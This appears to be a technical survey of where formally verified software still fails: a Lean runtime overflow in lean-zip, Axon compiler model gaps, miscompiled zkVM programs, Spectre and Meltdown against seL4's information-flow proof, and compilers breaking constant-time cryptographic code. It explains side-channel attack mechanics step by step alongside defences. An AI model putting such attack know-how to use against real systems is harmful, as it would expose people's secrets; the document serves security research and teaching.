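Both attacks work because the parser takes a number from an untrusted file and passes it unchecked to the function that reads the data. A check in the parser would have stopped both files, but other Lean programs would still have had the runtime bug. According to the release notes of Lean (2026) for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April, the runtime now checks the arithmetic and throws an out-of-memory error instead of allocating a block that is too small.

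kirancodes takes the clean result for the application code as evidence that verification works. Some of the credit probably belongs to the Lean language, which rules out most memory errors whether or not anyone proves theorems about a program. The archive parser had no theorems, and the agent found no memory errors of its own there either. The tools were also looking for crashes and memory errors, so they could have missed a decompressor that quietly returned the wrong bytes. For that, the theorem is better evidence than the fuzzing.

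### Was the proof wrong?

The blog post's title drew the objection that Lean had not proved anything false. The overflow was in the runtime, and a separate component, the kernel, checks proofs. Anyone who distrusts one kernel can use another, and a presentation by Lean (2026) lists independent kernels written in several programming languages. The theorem about lean-zip still held after the developers repaired the runtime.

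Bugs outside the verified code still matter because people run the whole program. If an attacker takes over a computer through a malicious ZIP file, the harm to the owner is the same even if the faulty line was in the runtime. An overflow can also overwrite data that the verified functions are using, so they may return wrong results even though their code is correct.

Both the objection about the theorem and the reply about what users may conclude from it are right. De Moura's essay contains the stronger claim that verified components fit together correctly by construction when each is proved against a shared specification. lean-zip does not contradict this, because neither the parser nor the runtime had such a proof. But most verified programs will run alongside unverified components like these for some time, and de Moura accepts that there is a real gap between lean-zip and a fully verified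 software stack.

### A rule missing from the machine model

The Axon compiler, which Claude Code wrote and verified in 34 days, had a bug that was harder to assign to either side of the trust boundary. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) reports that the compiler was storing values in a processor register called x18. On Arm processors, x18 is a general-purpose register, but macOS reserves it, so a value that a program keeps there may change.

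A test exposed the bug when a compiled program's output differed from that of a reference version. Rinard thinks a project relying on proof alone could easily have missed it. Axon's machine model describes the hardware, which allows programs to use x18. The operating system forbids it, and the model had no obvious place for that rule. Rinard's fix was an explicit check that stops the compiler from using x18 or two registers reserved for the linker.

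Axon's model of fused multiply-add instructions is also known to be inaccurate. The model rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition, while the real processor rounds only once, at the end. For example, if a machine keeps two significant digits and computes 1.1 × 1.1 − 1.2, the product is 1.21. Rounding it to 1.2 before subtracting gives 0, but rounding only at the end gives 0.01. The proof still succeeds because Axon's definition of its source language contains the same extra rounding.

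Rinard did not examine the verified code, consistent with the claim that Levine questioned. No proof checks the parser, the printer, or the definitions of the source language and the machine, which together come to roughly 1,900 lines. Rinard only scanned these lines and judged them broadly plausible.

### Cryptographic proofs of miscompiled programs

Compiler bugs can also undermine the cryptographic proofs produced by zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs). A zkVM runs a program and produces a proof that it ran correctly, which other people can check without rerunning the program. Blockchains use zkVMs to avoid repeating heavy computations. The proof covers a single run of the compiled binary, so if the compiler has mistranslated the source, the zkVM can produce a valid proof of the wrong result.

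Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) tested how readily this happens in *Proving the Wrong Program*. They collected 88 known miscompilation bugs in the Rust compiler and in LLVM, which it depends on. For each bug, they wrote a program to trigger it and compiled that program twice, once with the bug present and once with only that bug fixed. 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output on the zkVM SP1, and 46 did on Jolt, another zkVM. Many of the rest did not matter because zkVMs use a small instruction set, without the vector or floating-point instructions that some of the bugs require.

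Existing programs seldom trigger these bugs by accident. Tan and colleagues took 13 programs from 10 popular SP1 projects and compiled them with and without each of the 48 bugs. In 447 of the 552 combinations that compiled, the two binaries were identical, so the bug could not affect the program. In nine more, only the layout differed. The other 96 pairs gave matching outputs on every input tried. This is weaker evidence because some programs had only a few inputs.

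The results were less reassuring when someone tried to trigger a compiler bug deliberately. An AI agent looked for changes to a program that were correct as written but that a buggy compiler would mistranslate. It succeeded in 12 of 366 attempts, affecting 11 of 20 projects. In four cases the program gave a wrong output, including one where an Ethereum client rejected a valid block. In the other eight the program failed on a valid input. The study included only publicly known compiler bugs, so it cannot measure the danger from a bug that an attacker has found and kept secret.

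Verifying the zkVM or the program's source would not prevent this, because both are correct. No verified compiler for Rust exists. Tan and colleagues suggest translation validation, which suits these programs because their developers rarely rebuild them. A simpler precaution is to compile each change with a second compiler that has more recent fixes, and to investigate any difference between the binaries.

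### Where nobody looked

These searches are too few and too different to yield a failure rate for verified software. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study of bugs in verified software, the Csmith tests that included CompCert. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 verified systems in use, including software for an airport shuttle and a nuclear power station, but none of the three research prototypes that Fonseca and colleagues examined.

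Where people find bugs also depends on where they search. Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the bugs lie at the interface with verified code rather than in the rest of the trusted computing base, such as the operating system, but they excluded bugs in the operating system, the verifier's core and the hardware from their study. Tan and colleagues likewise assumed that the zkVM was correct. The lack of hardware faults in either study's results is therefore not evidence that such faults are rare.

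The tests also checked for crashes, memory errors and wrong outputs, so they would have missed a program that always gives the right answer but reveals a password by how long it takes.

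## How does Spectre leak data that a kernel is proved to protect?

How long a program takes depends partly on the processor's caches. Reading a value already in the cache might take 40 processor cycles, while fetching it from main memory might take 250. The numbers vary from chip to chip, but the gap is large enough for an ordinary program to measure.

### What a cache gives away

Suppose two programs can both read a table with 256 entries. Each entry lies in its own cache line, the block of memory (often 64 bytes) that a cache loads as a unit, and none of the table is in the cache yet. One program, the victim, looks up the entry whose number is its secret. The other program then reads every entry and times each read:

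| Entry | Cycles |
|---|---|
| 82 | 251 |
| 83 | 41 |
| 84 | 248 |

All the other entries are slow too, so the secret is 83. The observer has read only memory that it was allowed to read. If the two programs share no memory, the observer can instead fill the cache with its own data and later check which parts of that data the victim's accesses pushed out.

This leak depends on the victim using a secret to choose a memory address, which programmers of cryptographic code have long tried to avoid. Spectre gets around this precaution by exploiting memory accesses that the victim's program never makes when executed correctly.

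### Spectre and the bounds check

When a processor reaches a branch, the value that determines which path to take often hasn't arrived from memory yet. Instead of waiting, the processor uses past behaviour to predict the path and starts executing it. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and takes the other path. The discarded work is called transient execution.

Consider a kernel function that reads from an array a with n = 16 entries:

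> if (i < n) { y = a[i]; z = b[64 × y]; }

The check ensures that the function never reads past the end of a, and a proof assistant can verify this. Now suppose a program calls the function with i = 1000:

1. The value of n is not in the cache, so the comparison has to wait.
2. The check succeeded on earlier calls, so the processor predicts that it will succeed again.
3. The processor reads a[1000], which is outside the array. That address happens to hold a secret byte, 83.
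4. It reads b[64 × 83], which brings that line of b into the cache.
5. The value of n arrives. Since 1000 is not less than 16, the processor restores the old values of y and z and continues as if it had never entered the braces.

The registers and memory contain no trace of the secret value, 83, but the line of b that it selected is still in the cache. Anyone who can time accesses to b can recover the value.

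This is variant 1 of Spectre, and it does not need a bounds check. *An Analysis of Speculative Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (Kirzner and Morrison, 2021) gives an example with two tests, one for command A and one for command B. A command can't be both, so the compiler may let the code for A reuse the register that holds a pointer needed for B. If the processor wrongly predicts that both tests succeed, it treats a number supplied by the user as an address to read from. The compiler made no mistake, and CompCert's theorem would allow the same choice, because the theorem covers only a program's observable behavior and no correct run executes both pieces of code.

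### Meltdown

Spectre relies on the victim's own code. In Meltdown, disclosed alongside Spectre in January 2018, the attacker's own program reads a kernel address. Operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory mapped in every program's address space, marked as off limits. De Oliveira and Dutra explain in *µVM A microarchitectural Intermediate Language for Speculative Execution Testing* that the affected processors enforced this restriction only when the forbidden read was about to become final. Until then, later instructions could use the value and load a cache line that depended on it.

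The permission check eventually takes effect, and the processor reports a fault. The program never has the secret in a register, but the cache line remains in the cache. Operating systems responded by removing almost all of the kernel's memory from the address space while ordinary programs run, so the forbidden read cannot fetch it.

### What seL4's information-flow theorem states

Five years earlier, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013), in *From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, had proved that seL4's C code protects confidential data. Their theorem applies to a system divided into partitions, with a policy that sets which partitions may send information to which others. They assume that all code in every partition is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's source code.

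For a partition p, write s ~p t if everything that p may learn about directly is the same in states s and t. The theorem reduces to a condition on single steps. Take any two reachable states s and t, and let s′ and t′ be the states one step later:

If s ~p t, s and t agree on the scheduler's data, and s and t agree on the running partition's contents whenever the policy lets that partition send information to p, then s′ ~p t′.

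If the policy forbids the running partition from sending anything to p, p's view must end up the same however the running partition's contents differ between s and t. Since the condition holds for each step, it holds for runs of any length. This form of noninterference is called nonleakage. It allows a partition's view to reveal that others have run, which the fixed schedule reveals anyway, but not what they contain.

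The state in this theorem includes the processor's registers, the memory that programs can access, the kernel's own data and the interrupt settings, but not caches or branch predictors. Time appears only as a count of timer ticks. One step covers everything a partition does between two ticks, so the state doesn't record the difference between 40 and 250 cycles.

### Why the attack is not a counterexample

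To refute the theorem, someone would need two runs in which the secret differs, the premises hold, and p's view in the model comes out different. Suppose the function with the bounds check were part of the kernel, and compare a run in which the secret byte is 83 with one in which it is 84:

| After the kernel rejects i = 1000 | Secret is 83 | Secret is 84 | In the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the caller | error | error | yes |
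| Caller's registers and memory | unchanged | unchanged | yes |
| Line of b in the cache | 83 | 84 | no |
| Time to read b[64 × 83] | 40 cycles | 250 cycles | no |

The rows that belong to the model agree, as the theorem requires.

Once the caller measures the time and stores the result, one of its registers holds 40 in the first run and 250 in the second. Registers are part of the model, so the two runs now differ in a way that the theorem rules out. The theorem does not apply here, however, because Murray and colleagues assume that a program's only sources of information are its registers and the memory it may read, so that these determine what it does next. A clock is another source, so this assumption about hardware is false on the real machine.

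Denying an attacker a clock is also hard. *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (2026) is about cloud attacks that use remote timers, and it cites a browser attack on Apple devices that needs no timer.

This model could also miss secrets stored outside the caches. Murray and colleagues give the example of a new chip with extra registers that the kernel never reads and that somebody forgot to clear between partitions. One partition could store a message there for the next to read, and the proof might still succeed.

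### What survives, and what people may wrongly conclude

Spectre, like other side channels, does not break functional correctness or integrity. The kernel still returns results its specification allows, and the processor discards transient writes before they can change memory.

Part of the confidentiality result also still holds. The kernel does not expose secrets in registers, memory or its own data structures. Proving this revealed, for instance, a channel that developers who had worked on seL4 for years had not considered. seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it (a token that grants access) disappears, so a partition could have deleted its own capability and watched the effect to learn whether another partition still held one. Murray and colleagues closed the channel by requiring an undeletable spare copy of each such capability. The whole project took about 51 person-months.

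The theorem does not imply that secrets can't leak from a machine running seL4, and a system builder who concluded that it did would have been wrong even before Spectre.

The seL4 developers never hid that their proof excludes timing channels. In their 2013 paper, they acknowledge that timing channels through shared caches "certainly exist" in seL4, and suggest remedies such as flushing the caches whenever the system switches partitions. The seL4 Foundation now says that the proof's conclusion holds only for channels visible in the model, and that no information-flow proof can be absolute. Publishing the assumption and the ways it fails is honest, and it helps security evaluators see where to look.

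However, the 2013 paper's introduction says that seL4 provably enforces confidentiality, a claim that people are likely to repeat without the exception. Most people who hear that a kernel provably protects secrets will think that an attacker can't get them. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that proofs show what somebody has stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". A slide in Heiser's *Stop the Leaks! Towards Provable Information Security with seL4* (2018) adds the necessary label "SPATIAL ISOLATION ONLY!" to the security proofs.

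Both judgements seem right, and Spectre made the second more pressing. In 2013, a reader could reasonably have thought the timing exception concerned careless cryptographic code, or two malicious programs signalling to each other. Spectre can extract data that an innocent program or the kernel was never meant to use. The wording of the exception did not change in 2018, but it now covered far more. Saying that seL4 prevents leaks "through storage channels" would be accurate and add only a few words.

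### What seL4 had to change

On 25 December 2017, the developer cmr (2017) posted *x86 kernel address space side channels* to the seL4 mailing list, commenting on a new protection for Linux's kernel memory that slowed the system. cmr didn't think seL4 was "really impacted". The reason for the Linux work was Meltdown, which became public the following month.

By April, seL4's developers had concluded otherwise. Trustworthy Systems' *Crisis* (2018) reports that Meltdown affected seL4, that a program could use Spectre against the kernel, and that programs running on seL4 could certainly use it against each other. According to the release notes for seL4 9.0.0 (2018), the kernel on x86 processors keeps only the part needed to enter and leave it mapped while a program runs, and has a software defence against Spectre that is on by default. Programs remained exposed to one another, although system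 builders could choose to clear some of the processor's predictions at each switch between programs.

These protections slow the kernel. Trustworthy Systems expected the Meltdown fix to slow seL4 more than it slowed larger kernels, because a microkernel switches address spaces more often, and said that clearing the branch predictor on x86 carried a very high performance penalty. The seL4 developers had avoided function pointers, which hold the address of code to call, because they made the C code harder to reason about. By chance, this also left fewer of the jumps that another variant of Spectre exploits.

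seL4 had no proofs for x86 in early 2018, so Spectre could not invalidate any. An announcement on the seL4 mailing list that summer introduced the functional correctness proof for 64-bit x86, without the security proofs. The confidentiality theorem covered Arm processors, some of which were vulnerable to Spectre, and the developers were adding predictor flushes there too. seL4's release table lists the Meltdown and Spectre mitigations as unverified. Trustworthy Systems remarked that the Meltdown patch had surprisingly little effect on the formal model, which makes sense because the model never included the leak that the patch closes.

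### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Most recent attacks descend from Spectre variant 2, which exploits the prediction of indirect branches. These are jumps, calls and returns whose destination comes from a register or memory. The processor predicts the destination using tables that different programs may share. An attacker who can plant an entry in such a table can pick existing kernel code that leaks data through the cache and make the kernel transiently jump to it.

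Three attacks from 2026 have measured leak rates. Trujillo and Yan describe one in *TONTOU*, and VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, describes another in *Branch Target Reuse* (2026). SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports the third, by researchers at CISPA and KU Leuven.

| Attack | Processor in the full attack | Kernel data leaked | Response |
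|---|---|---|---|
| TONTOU | AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | Linux patch for AMD |
| Branch Target Reuse | recent Intel | 8 bytes per second | Linux patch that clears predictions on all cores |
| RISC-V study | T-Head Xuantie C910 | 338 bytes per second | some Linux patches |

The rates are low. At 5.47 bytes per second, an attacker would need about six years to copy one gigabyte, but only six seconds to copy a 32-byte key once they know where it is. Trujillo and Yan searched for the file in which Linux keeps its password hashes and found it in five of ten attempts, which took 18 minutes on average. In a separate test, about 92% of the bytes they leaked were correct.

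Kernels usually protect an indirect branch by clearing or isolating the branch predictor beforehand, either on entry to the kernel or just before the branch. TONTOU exploits the unavoidable gap between this step and the branch, which on Zen 2 is six bytes of instructions. An ordinary program can set a timer so that an interrupt sometimes arrives within the gap. The processor then runs the kernel's interrupt handler, and the attacker has arranged for this to plant a bad prediction again.

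The defence that TONTOU bypasses replaced earlier ones that had also been defeated. Linux first turned indirect jumps into returns. The Retbleed attack showed that returns could be mispredicted too, so AMD routed them through one central return whose prediction the kernel cleans on entry. After an attack called Inception got around this, AMD added the step that TONTOU bypasses, which runs just before each return. Each fix closed a demonstrated leak, but none came with a proof that it ruled out further leaks.

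The vendors disagree about how much to do. AMD's bulletin lists Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), though Trujillo and Yan saw no mispredictions on Zen 4 in their standard test. They caused mispredictions in the kernel on Intel processors but built no complete attack there. Intel (2026) plans no new guidance. Arm told Trujillo and Yan that it does not actively protect against this type of leakage. One fix on AMD is to clear all indirect predictions on every entry to the kernel, but they say this would carry a hefty performance penalty. Linux's patch strengthens the existing defence instead.

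Branch Target Reuse affects systems that generate machine code while they run, such as browsers. When such a system replaces a piece of code with another in the same memory, the processor may keep the old prediction and transiently jump into the middle of the new code. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that processors from all three makers are exposed. VUSec's complete attacks were on Linux. For Firefox, VUSec estimated a leak rate of tens of bytes per second but did not build a full exploit. Linux now clears the predictions on every core when it reuses memory in this way, and tries to avoid such reuse so that it seldom has to clear them.

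*SLAP* (Kim, Genkin and Yarom, 2025) describes an attack on Apple's chips that exploits predictions about the address a load will read from, so it needs no mispredicted branch. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)* describes VMScape, an attack on cloud systems that exploits the incomplete separation of branch predictions between virtual machines and their host. In November 2026, Google Cloud told customers to patch their operating systems against three more side channels in AMD's Turin server processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026).

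None of the three attacks in the table was tested on a verified kernel or hypervisor. All three targeted Linux, and VUSec also attacked Firefox and the language runtime GraalVM. Some of seL4's design choices would probably help. The kernel does not compile programs inside itself, so VUSec's attack on Linux has no direct equivalent. It also keeps interrupts off while it runs and checks for them only at set points in long operations, so a timer could not divert it in the middle of a return. The developers chose this design to keep the kernel's code simple, and the confidentiality theorem would still hold for a kernel that TONTOU could attack.

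## Do compilers keep constant-time code constant-time?

Cryptographic libraries often share a processor's caches with untrusted programs. The standard defence is to write constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Despite the name, this code may take longer to encrypt a long message than a short one, as long as secrets do not affect the timing. But most developers write it in languages such as C, and the compiler decides which branches and memory accesses end up in the binary.

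### The leakage trace

Many cryptographic schemes compute xᵏ mod p with a secret exponent k. A common method squares a running result for each bit of k in turn and, if the bit is 1, also multiplies it by x. Rounds with this extra multiplication take longer, so anyone who can time each round can read off k.

Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte, in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, give a definition that rules this out without mentioning time. While a program runs, record the outcome of every branch and the address of every memory access, in order. This list is the program's leakage trace. A program P is constant-time if

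> trace(P, i) = trace(P, j)

for any two inputs i and j that differ only in their secrets. This is noninterference again, with the trace as the observer's view. The exponentiation program fails because its trace contains "true" for every 1 in k and "false" for every 0.

To repair it, the program can do the multiplication in every round and then keep or discard the product. It can make this choice without a branch by using a bitmask. If b is the secret bit, these two lines set x to y when b is 1 and leave x alone when b is 0:

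> mask = −b
>
> x = (y & mask) | (x & ~mask)

In a processor's arithmetic, −1 is a row of ones. The operators &, | and ~ mean "and", "or" and "not", applied to each bit. With four-bit numbers, y = 1010 and x = 0110:

| | b = 1 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| mask | 1111 | 0000 |
| y & mask | 1010 | 0000 |
| x & ~mask | 0000 | 0110 |
| new x | 1010 (y) | 0110 (old x) |

The same operations run in both cases. Yet version 5.0 of Clang, the LLVM project's C compiler, turned these lines into the equivalent of the following when Barthe and colleagues compiled them for 32-bit x86 with optimisation on:

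> if (b) x = y

The trace of the compiled program now contains b.

Clang has no correctness theorem, but this translation would satisfy CompCert's. That theorem covers only observable behaviour, and both versions always leave the same value in x. Neither the source nor the theorem requires the choice to be made without a branch. A compiler can therefore be proved correct and still produce code that leaks a key the source protected.

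### Leaks in five libraries

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested how often compilers break constant-time code in practice. They compiled eight well-known cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures with GCC 5 to 13 and LLVM 5 to 18, at up to seven optimisation levels, which gave 5,716 working binaries. They ran each binary in an emulator with several different secret keys and recorded its branches and memory addresses. They fixed all random numbers, so any difference between the traces had to come from the key. They then excluded leaks already in the source code, using a list they made by hand.

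About 7.5% of the binaries had at least one secret-dependent branch, and 6.4% had at least one secret-dependent memory access. The affected libraries were BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL\* and Libsodium. HACL\* stands out because its developers had formally verified that its source was free of such leaks, and their proof still holds for the source.

The other three libraries, OpenSSL, WolfSSL and MbedTLS, are not necessarily safer. Many of the leaks were in code for elliptic curves and RSA, two kinds of public-key cryptography. These three libraries protect most of their code for these with blinding, which mixes random values into the computation to hide variations in timing. The study excluded blinded code.

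Schneider and colleagues traced some of the leaks to particular transformations. All the examples below come from LLVM.

| Library | Source code | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | selects a value with a bitmask | a branch on RISC-V and 32-bit x86; a secret-dependent address on 32-bit Arm and MIPS |
| BearSSL | selects a value with a bitmask | a secret-dependent address on 64-bit x86 and 64-bit Arm |
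| Botan | combines a number with a carry that may be 0 | a branch on RISC-V that skips the operation if the carry is 0 |
| BoringSSL | tests a condition with several parts | a separate branch for each part on 32-bit Arm, MIPS and 32-bit x86 |

In the bitmask examples, an early LLVM pass replaces the arithmetic with a general "select" operation, which a later, processor-specific pass translates into machine instructions. On 64-bit x86 the result is often a conditional move, which selects between two values without branching and is normally safe. In BearSSL, however, LLVM used the conditional move to select between two addresses and then read only from the selected one, so the secret affected which memory the program accessed.

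The shortcut in Botan doesn't make sense even as an optimisation, because skipping such a fast operation takes longer than doing it. In BoringSSL, the separate branches reveal which part of the condition decided the outcome, which a single test of the whole condition would not.

Leaks were more common on MIPS, RISC-V and 32-bit x86 than on the architectures that developers use most. Newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks, and the number rose sharply with LLVM 12, which began to simplify bitmasks more aggressively. Switching off optimisation reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them. Small changes to the source could also introduce leaks. One widely copied piece of bitmask code stayed constant-time under every compiler in the study, but a leak appeared when the researchers moved the mask into a separate function. They found no way to tell from the source alone whether a pattern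 was safe.

These figures do not measure how many libraries an attacker could break, because the study did not try to exploit the leaks, and some may reveal a single bit or nothing useful. The study could also have missed leaks, since it compared only a few runs of each program and ignored instructions whose own timing varies.

One compiler-introduced leak in 2024 led to an attack on the reference code for ML-KEM (formerly Kyber), a standard method, meant to withstand quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) describes how a researcher named Purnal discovered that Clang had undone the programmers' protection in code with nested loops. The problem can also occur without loops. An earlier draft by Arranz Olmos and colleagues cites a case in which Clang introduced branches when compiling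 straight-line code from Fiat-Crypto, a verified code generator, for 64-bit RISC-V.

Researchers have proposed extra compiler passes, as well as annotations that would switch off dangerous optimisations for marked variables. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2024 that neither LLVM nor GCC had adopted these proposals.

### How to prove that compilation adds no leak

CompCert's correctness proof relates one run of the source program to one run of the compiled program. Constant-time is a property of two runs of the same program, so a proof that compilation preserves it has to relate four runs, two of the source program and two of the compiled program. The diagram for a single step is therefore a cube instead of the square used in the correctness proof.

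The most obvious approach would be to prove that the compiled program has the same trace as the source. This fails for most optimisations, because they remove memory accesses or add new ones. A weaker condition is enough: whenever the two source traces agree, the two compiled traces must agree as well. For many passes, this follows if some function F computes the compiled program's trace from the source program's. Let S be the source and C the compiled program. Then

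> trace(C, i) = F(trace(S, i)) = F(trace(S, j)) = trace(C, j)

The middle step holds because S is constant-time. F may also use public data, but no secrets.

Suppose a compiler runs out of registers and moves a variable to the stack. The added memory accesses are at fixed distances from the top of the stack, so both runs' traces gain the same entries and F exists. No such F exists for the bitmask that became a branch, because the compiled trace contains b, and neither the source trace nor the public data determines b.

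Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020) applied this kind of reasoning to CompCert in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*. The original compiler, version 3.4, did not preserve constant-time. On 32-bit processors, for example, it compared two 64-bit numbers by comparing their upper halves first and their lower halves only if necessary. It also added a branch when converting certain integers to floating point, because x86 has no instruction for this. The researchers replaced these branches with conditional moves.

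They then proved that 17 of the compiler's 20 passes preserve the constant-time property. Six of these leave the trace unchanged, and five at most delete entries from it. Only one needed a direct proof with the cube: the pass that arranges the code in a line and sometimes reverses a condition, so that a "true" in the trace becomes "false". The project took about half a person-year and made the formal development 14% larger. Programs built with the modified compiler ran 1.45% slower on average than those built with the original.

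However, the theorem covers only x86 and starts from a simplified form of C. The researchers proved two passes correct but did not prove that they preserve the constant-time property. They also dropped support for switch statements and for functions that take or return whole structures. Cryptographic code can usually do without these features, but existing libraries may need changes.

Jasmin is a language designed for cryptography. Its programmers control the code almost instruction by instruction but can still use loops, functions, arrays and named variables. They label each input as public or secret, and a type checker rejects any program in which a branch or memory address depends on a secret. Jasmin's compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. Barthe and colleagues found that, on long messages, the Jasmin version of the cipher ChaCha20 ran 20 times faster than a C version compiled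 with their modified CompCert, which doesn't support vector instructions.

Researchers have also proved, in more than ten thousand lines of Coq, that Jasmin's compiler keeps constant-time code constant-time. But the proof covers an older version of the compiler, and according to Arranz Olmos and colleagues, nobody has updated it for the current one.

### Speculative constant-time

Constant-time code can still leak through Spectre, because the trace records only the branches and accesses of a correct run. A stronger definition lets the attacker control the processor's predictions. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2026), in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*, represent these as a list d, which dictates the direction the processor takes at each branch. A program is speculative constant-time if

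> trace(P, i, d) = trace(P, j, d)

for every list d and any two inputs i and j that differ only in their secrets. The trace now includes what the processor does transiently.

Their example is a program that is constant-time but not speculative constant-time:

1. The program stores a secret in a[5].
2. A loop overwrites a[0] to a[9] with public values.
3. The program reads a[5] into v.
4. It accesses memory at address v.

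In every correct run, v is public by the time the program uses it as an address. But an attacker can train the processor to predict that the loop will end immediately. Steps 3 and 4 then run transiently with the secret still in a[5].

A programmer can prevent this by putting a fence, an instruction that stops speculation, after every branch, but that is slow. Selective speculative load hardening is faster. The program keeps a flag that records whether the processor has mispredicted a branch. After the loop, it sets the flag if i is not 10, then replaces v with 0 if the flag is set. It does both with conditional moves, which the processor does not predict. This protection slows a fast implementation of ML-KEM by about 1%.

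The 2026 paper also shows how to check for such leaks with existing tools that don't model speculation. The method rewrites the program so that d becomes an ordinary extra input. The original program is speculative constant-time exactly when the rewritten one is constant-time.

Compilers can undo this protection too. In a correct run the flag is never set, so code that depends on it looks redundant. Arranz Olmos and colleagues showed that GCC 12.3 removes such code at its first optimisation level.

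Turning optimisation off does not solve the problem. In one example, a program has a variable r, which is 0, and an array p with a single entry. The program writes a secret to p[1], just past the end of the array, only if a public number differs from itself. It then uses r to look up an entry in a table. By the rules of the source language, r stays 0 even if the processor wrongly executes the write. Without optimisation, however, GCC keeps r on the stack exactly where p[1] would be. The transient write puts the secret into r, and the table lookup leaks it.

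Jasmin had a similar problem. To save space, its compiler lets two arrays share part of the stack if the program finishes with one before it starts using the other. Suppose the first array held a secret and a loop fills the second with zeros. If the processor speculatively skips the loop, a read from the second array returns the secret. Jasmin's type checker had accepted such programs as speculative constant-time. The researchers point out that an ordinary signing function can fit this pattern, because it first processes a secret key and then sets up an array for the message.

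They repaired this by changing the rules for source programs and left the compiler's sharing of memory unchanged. Under the new rules, a programmer must assume that uninitialised memory may contain secrets, and the type checker enforces this. Of the programs in Jasmin's cryptographic library, libjade, only ML-KEM failed the stricter check. The researchers inspected the rejected code by hand, concluded that it read only public values, and added annotations marking those values as public. The annotations don't slow the program down, but the checker doesn't verify that they are correct.

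With the new rules, the researchers proved in Coq that a small model compiler, with nine passes based on Jasmin's, preserves speculative constant-time, at least against Spectre variant 1. They expect the same result for Jasmin itself, but proving it would be a large engineering project.

### A security proof that reaches assembly

A secret key can also be at risk if the compiled program computes something slightly different from the scheme that cryptographers analysed. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (Arranz-Olmos, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk for a highly optimised implementation of ML-KEM that the messaging app Signal uses.

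Cryptographers define the security of such a scheme by a game. The attacker knows the public key and may ask for the decryption of any ciphertexts except one, the challenge. They receive the challenge together with either the real secret inside it or a random value, and have to guess which. Pure guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

> | Pr[correct guess] − ½ |

Earlier work had proved the Jasmin source secure in this sense. The new theorem extends that result, along with functional correctness, to the assembly code.

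CompCert-style reasoning was not enough for this because ML-KEM uses rejection sampling, which draws random numbers until it gets one it can use. The program finishes with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long it may take. Jasmin's old formal semantics covered only deterministic programs that always finish. The researchers therefore gave Jasmin and its assembly code a new semantics that includes random choices, and proved the compiler correct again.

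The attacker in this game sees only the answers to their queries. They cannot measure time or influence the processor's predictions, and the paper explicitly excludes side channels. The theorem would therefore hold even if the compiler had turned a bitmask into a branch. Users must also trust Jasmin's preprocessor, the code that prints the assembly and the formal model of x86. Some of CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in its printing step.

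The same researchers now plan to check the assembly code itself for side channels, using a type system for speculative constant-time. This check would not depend on an old preservation proof, and they could combine it with the new theorem to cover attackers who can also observe timing.

### When the instruction itself takes longer

These definitions of the trace all record branches and addresses, but some processors also take longer to divide or multiply certain numbers. In the KyberSlash attack, a division whose dividend depended on a secret let an attacker recover a private key from an implementation of ML-KEM. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues explain in *Let's DOIT* that programmers used to deal with such instructions by reading the manuals or timing instructions on the chips they had, which gave no assurance about later chips.

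Processor makers have since published lists of instructions whose timing does not depend on their data:

| | Arm DIT | Intel DOIT | RISC-V Zkt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 2020 | 2022 | 2021 |
| Software must switch it on | yes | yes | no |
| Changes to the list | repeated removals | none apart from a clarification | none |

The first two names stand for data-independent timing and data-operand-independent timing. Intel's existing chips mostly behave this way already, and the mode lets future chips have faster instructions with data-dependent timing without breaking cryptographic code. Arm's removals weaken its guarantee, since a program written to an earlier list may use an instruction that a later chip no longer covers. On some Intel processors, the timing of certain vector instructions can still depend on their data under some settings.

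Software has been slow to use these modes. Arranz-Olmos and colleagues found only two cases: the Linux kernel switches on Arm's mode, and a package for the Go programming language supports Intel's. Some Linux developers opposed Intel's version, and one wrote that it "looks exactly like a CPU vulnerability". Even with the mode on, the compiler must use only listed instructions on secrets. Mainstream languages and compilers cannot ensure this because they don't distinguish secret values from other values.

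Jasmin's type checker already tracks secrets, and the researchers extended it to reject code that uses unlisted Intel instructions on secret data, even during transient execution. In effect, they added the operands of unlisted instructions to the trace. The change only slightly slowed optimised code that uses vector instructions, but it greatly slowed simple reference code that rotates bits.

Even then, the result concerns the number of processor cycles. Modern chips vary their clock speed, and the speed can depend on the data they process, so two runs with equal cycle counts may still take different amounts of time. Intel's guarantee and the Jasmin work both exclude this effect.

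### The case for specialised compilers, and against

Testing can find leaks in a binary but cannot show that none remain, and C code that today's compilers keep constant-time may stop being constant-time with the next compiler release. A compiler proved to preserve constant-time removes that risk for every program it accepts. It also lets programmers check the source instead of the binary, so an error message can point to a line they wrote. Jasmin's use in Signal shows that such a compiler can produce code good enough for a popular product.

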